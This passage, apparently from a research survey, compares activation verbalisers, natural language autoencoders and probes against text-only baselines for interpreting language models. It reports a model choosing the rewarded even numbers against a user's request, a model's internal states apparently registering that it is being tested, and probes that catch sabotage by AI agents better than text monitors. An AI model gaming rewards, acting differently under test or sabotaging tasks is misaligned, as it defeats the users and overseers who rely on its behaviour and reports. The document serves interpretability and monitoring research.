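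*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a task from earlier work, in which the verbaliser has to name, for example, the currency of a country mentioned in the input. It compares two methods, Patchscopes and LIT, with a baseline in which the same language model is given only the input text and the question. Patchscopes inserts one token's activation into an unmodified model, while LIT trains the verbaliser to answer questions from the activations of all the tokens.

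| Average accuracy over six kinds of question | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

They also trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input from activations, then gave its reconstructions to an ordinary Llama, which also averaged 0.64. So the activations contain enough of the text to explain LIT's score, although this doesn't show that LIT works by reconstructing the input.

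To test whether verbalisers reveal information that the text lacks, Li and colleagues invented people with a home country, a favourite food and so on, and trained the target model on their biographies. When the names and attributes were both made up, the target model learned the facts, but both verbalisers scored zero on every attribute. When the researchers instead used realistic names and shuffled the attributes among them, the verbaliser's answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned, apparently because it was guessing from the names.

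Later verbalisers did better. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), models trained on a wider range of tasks recovered biographical facts and harmful tendencies that researchers had trained into the target model and that didn't appear in its input. The paper reports that the oracles' own training included no activations from models with such extra training. However, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that text inversion still makes these tools hard to evaluate, and they released a set of tests for evaluating them.

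*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used copies of a base model that were each trained further to hint at a different secret word without saying it. When three of these copies received identical text, a single verbaliser, trained only on the base model, gave a different answer for each. Text inversion can't produce these differences, because the text was the same.

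### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question about it. Its verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a short description, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation $\hat h$. The autoencoder is trained to minimise $\|h - \hat h\|^2$. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained such autoencoders on three of Anthropic's Claude models, and the reconstructors recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations using the descriptions (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

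Much of that could come from describing the text. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues taught the verbaliser to summarise the text leading up to each activation, and this stage alone reached 30–40%. A verbaliser could also score well by quoting the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text explained 64% of the variance. An autoencoder that read the activations at 12 consecutive positions explained about 80%, and its descriptions quoted an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the text.

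*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction is the wrong test of an explanation. In a hypothetical example, the first half of a description links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second half interprets the state as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first half alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. Replacing the second half with a false account of the state's purpose changes the score only as far as the new words move the reconstructed vector. A description can therefore score well by identifying a state, whether or not it is right about what the state does.

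Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that deleting a true claim from a description hurts reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was noisy. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training. The claims they tested were about the text, so anyone can check them by reading it. An auditor mostly wants claims about the model's reasoning, which are harder to check.

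Evaluation awareness is hard to distinguish from sensitivity to test-like text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations more often mentioned being tested when the activations came from test transcripts than from real use, even when the model's output didn't mention it. Making the tests more realistic lowered the rate. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state tracking only artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. Devbunova found this confound in probes.

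Interventions are stronger evidence. In one experiment, the prompt revealed that even numbers would be rewarded, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description so that even numbers were penalised, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but say the state could be a representation of the instructions rather than a belief.

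How much a description adds also depends on who would otherwise read the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written and the native language of an essay's author. The model did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text, under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, did much better from the text alone. The descriptions thus revealed information that Qwen couldn't report when asked directly, but an auditor who could use Opus would not have needed them.

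The text gives less evidence about how the model would have behaved under different conditions. In another test by Bazzani and Mossing, an autoencoder's description had to show whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen's wrong answer. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They suspect that activations may carry little information of this kind. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several activation-based methods, including these autoencoders, predicted the effect of editing a prompt no better than a method that used only the transcript.

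### When a probe is worth using anyway

Probes on activations sometimes outperform strong language models that read only the text. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), a probe detected sabotage by AI agents better than every language model that monitored the text of the same steps, both overall and at a false-alarm rate of 1%. To save cost, the text monitors scored only about a quarter of the steps, while the probe scored all of them.

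A probe that only matches a text monitor can still be worth using because it takes less computation. The network computes its activations anyway, and a linear probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers needs only 4,096 multiplications per token, while a separate monitor with eight billion parameters needs billions. An n-gram classifier also takes little computation, so a probe that can't beat one doesn't have this advantage over it.

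A company that uses a probe to select conversations for closer review doesn't need to know what the probe tracks, provided that it catches enough of the conversations that need review and raises few false alarms. As the harmful-request probes showed, accuracy on matched data is a poor guide to this performance, so the company has to measure it on the kind of traffic the probe will screen. A low error rate is not enough to support an auditor's report that a model "knows" it is being tested, because that is a claim about the model itself.
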